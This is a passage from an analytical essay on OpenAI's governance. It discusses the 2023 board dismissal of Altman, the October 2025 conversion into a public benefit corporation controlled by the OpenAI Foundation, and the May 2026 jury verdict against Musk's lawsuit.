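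It is also unclear why OpenAI's directors acted. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the promised review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The summary also described the firing as within the directors' broad discretion but not required by Altman's conduct. Ziniti (2024), in *The AI & Legal Update #1*, quotes the finding that the board "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". The summary should be read with some caution because the new board had commissioned the review and returned Altman to his seat when it announced the results. On safety, however, the summary is consistent with what Shear wrote during the crisis.

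If that is right, the directors were trying to supervise a chief executive, as ordinary boards also do, sometimes badly. Fried and Reiter allow for other motives but answer that double trouble followed regardless. The motive still matters to the lesson, because a board elected by investors might also have dismissed Altman over honesty. A clumsy dismissal for that reason is weak evidence of what happens when guardians sacrifice profit for a mission.

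### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own 47%. Fried and Reiter describe how the Foundation still keeps control. It alone appoints the corporation's directors and can veto a change of mission. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors within twelve months, but the Foundation can choose the replacements. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

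The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on much of this. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the public still suffered a "poignant loss" because the charity gave up its exclusive control over AGI, but he called OpenAI's original December 2024 proposal a "flagrant misappropriation".

That original proposal is what one would expect from amoral drift. The investment group SoftBank had reportedly made new funding conditional on the end of the profit cap, and OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control as well. The outcome fits less well with the chapter's suggestion that drift may be inevitable, because OpenAI needed the consent of two officials who held no shares in it, and they refused. Their refusal better supports the chapter's closing advice that citizens who fear AI should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

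Fried and Reiter think the risk they describe remains after the change, because directors who choose their own successors still control the business. They are right about formal authority. The Foundation's directors could dismiss Altman again, since most of them also sit on the corporation's board. But the dismissal might not last, because the staff can still leave and the value of their stakes is no longer capped. Microsoft, however, has less power than it had, because OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers. A decision to hold back one model might be easier to defend than a dismissal, since employees could keep their jobs, their equity and their chief executive. The committee's veto may therefore be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss Altman was in 2023.

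More investors may soon come under this arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI was planning a huge initial public offering, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People who buy shares on a stock exchange will not have helped negotiate the Foundation's powers, but they will be able to read about them before they buy.

### The verdict of May 2026

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Murray and Andhov's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) recounts that the nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to reject it. They found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding purpose. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) says they avoided a potentially landmark ruling. The jurors also did not have to decide whether the old board had been right about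 Altman.

In Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how mission-driven organisations govern themselves, sees in Musk's case against OpenAI the larger question of how the public should hold AI companies accountable. A lawsuit by a rival is an unpromising way to do this. Musk owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI could easily dismiss his complaint as sour grapes.

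In *Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI*, Murray and Andhov conclude that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed.
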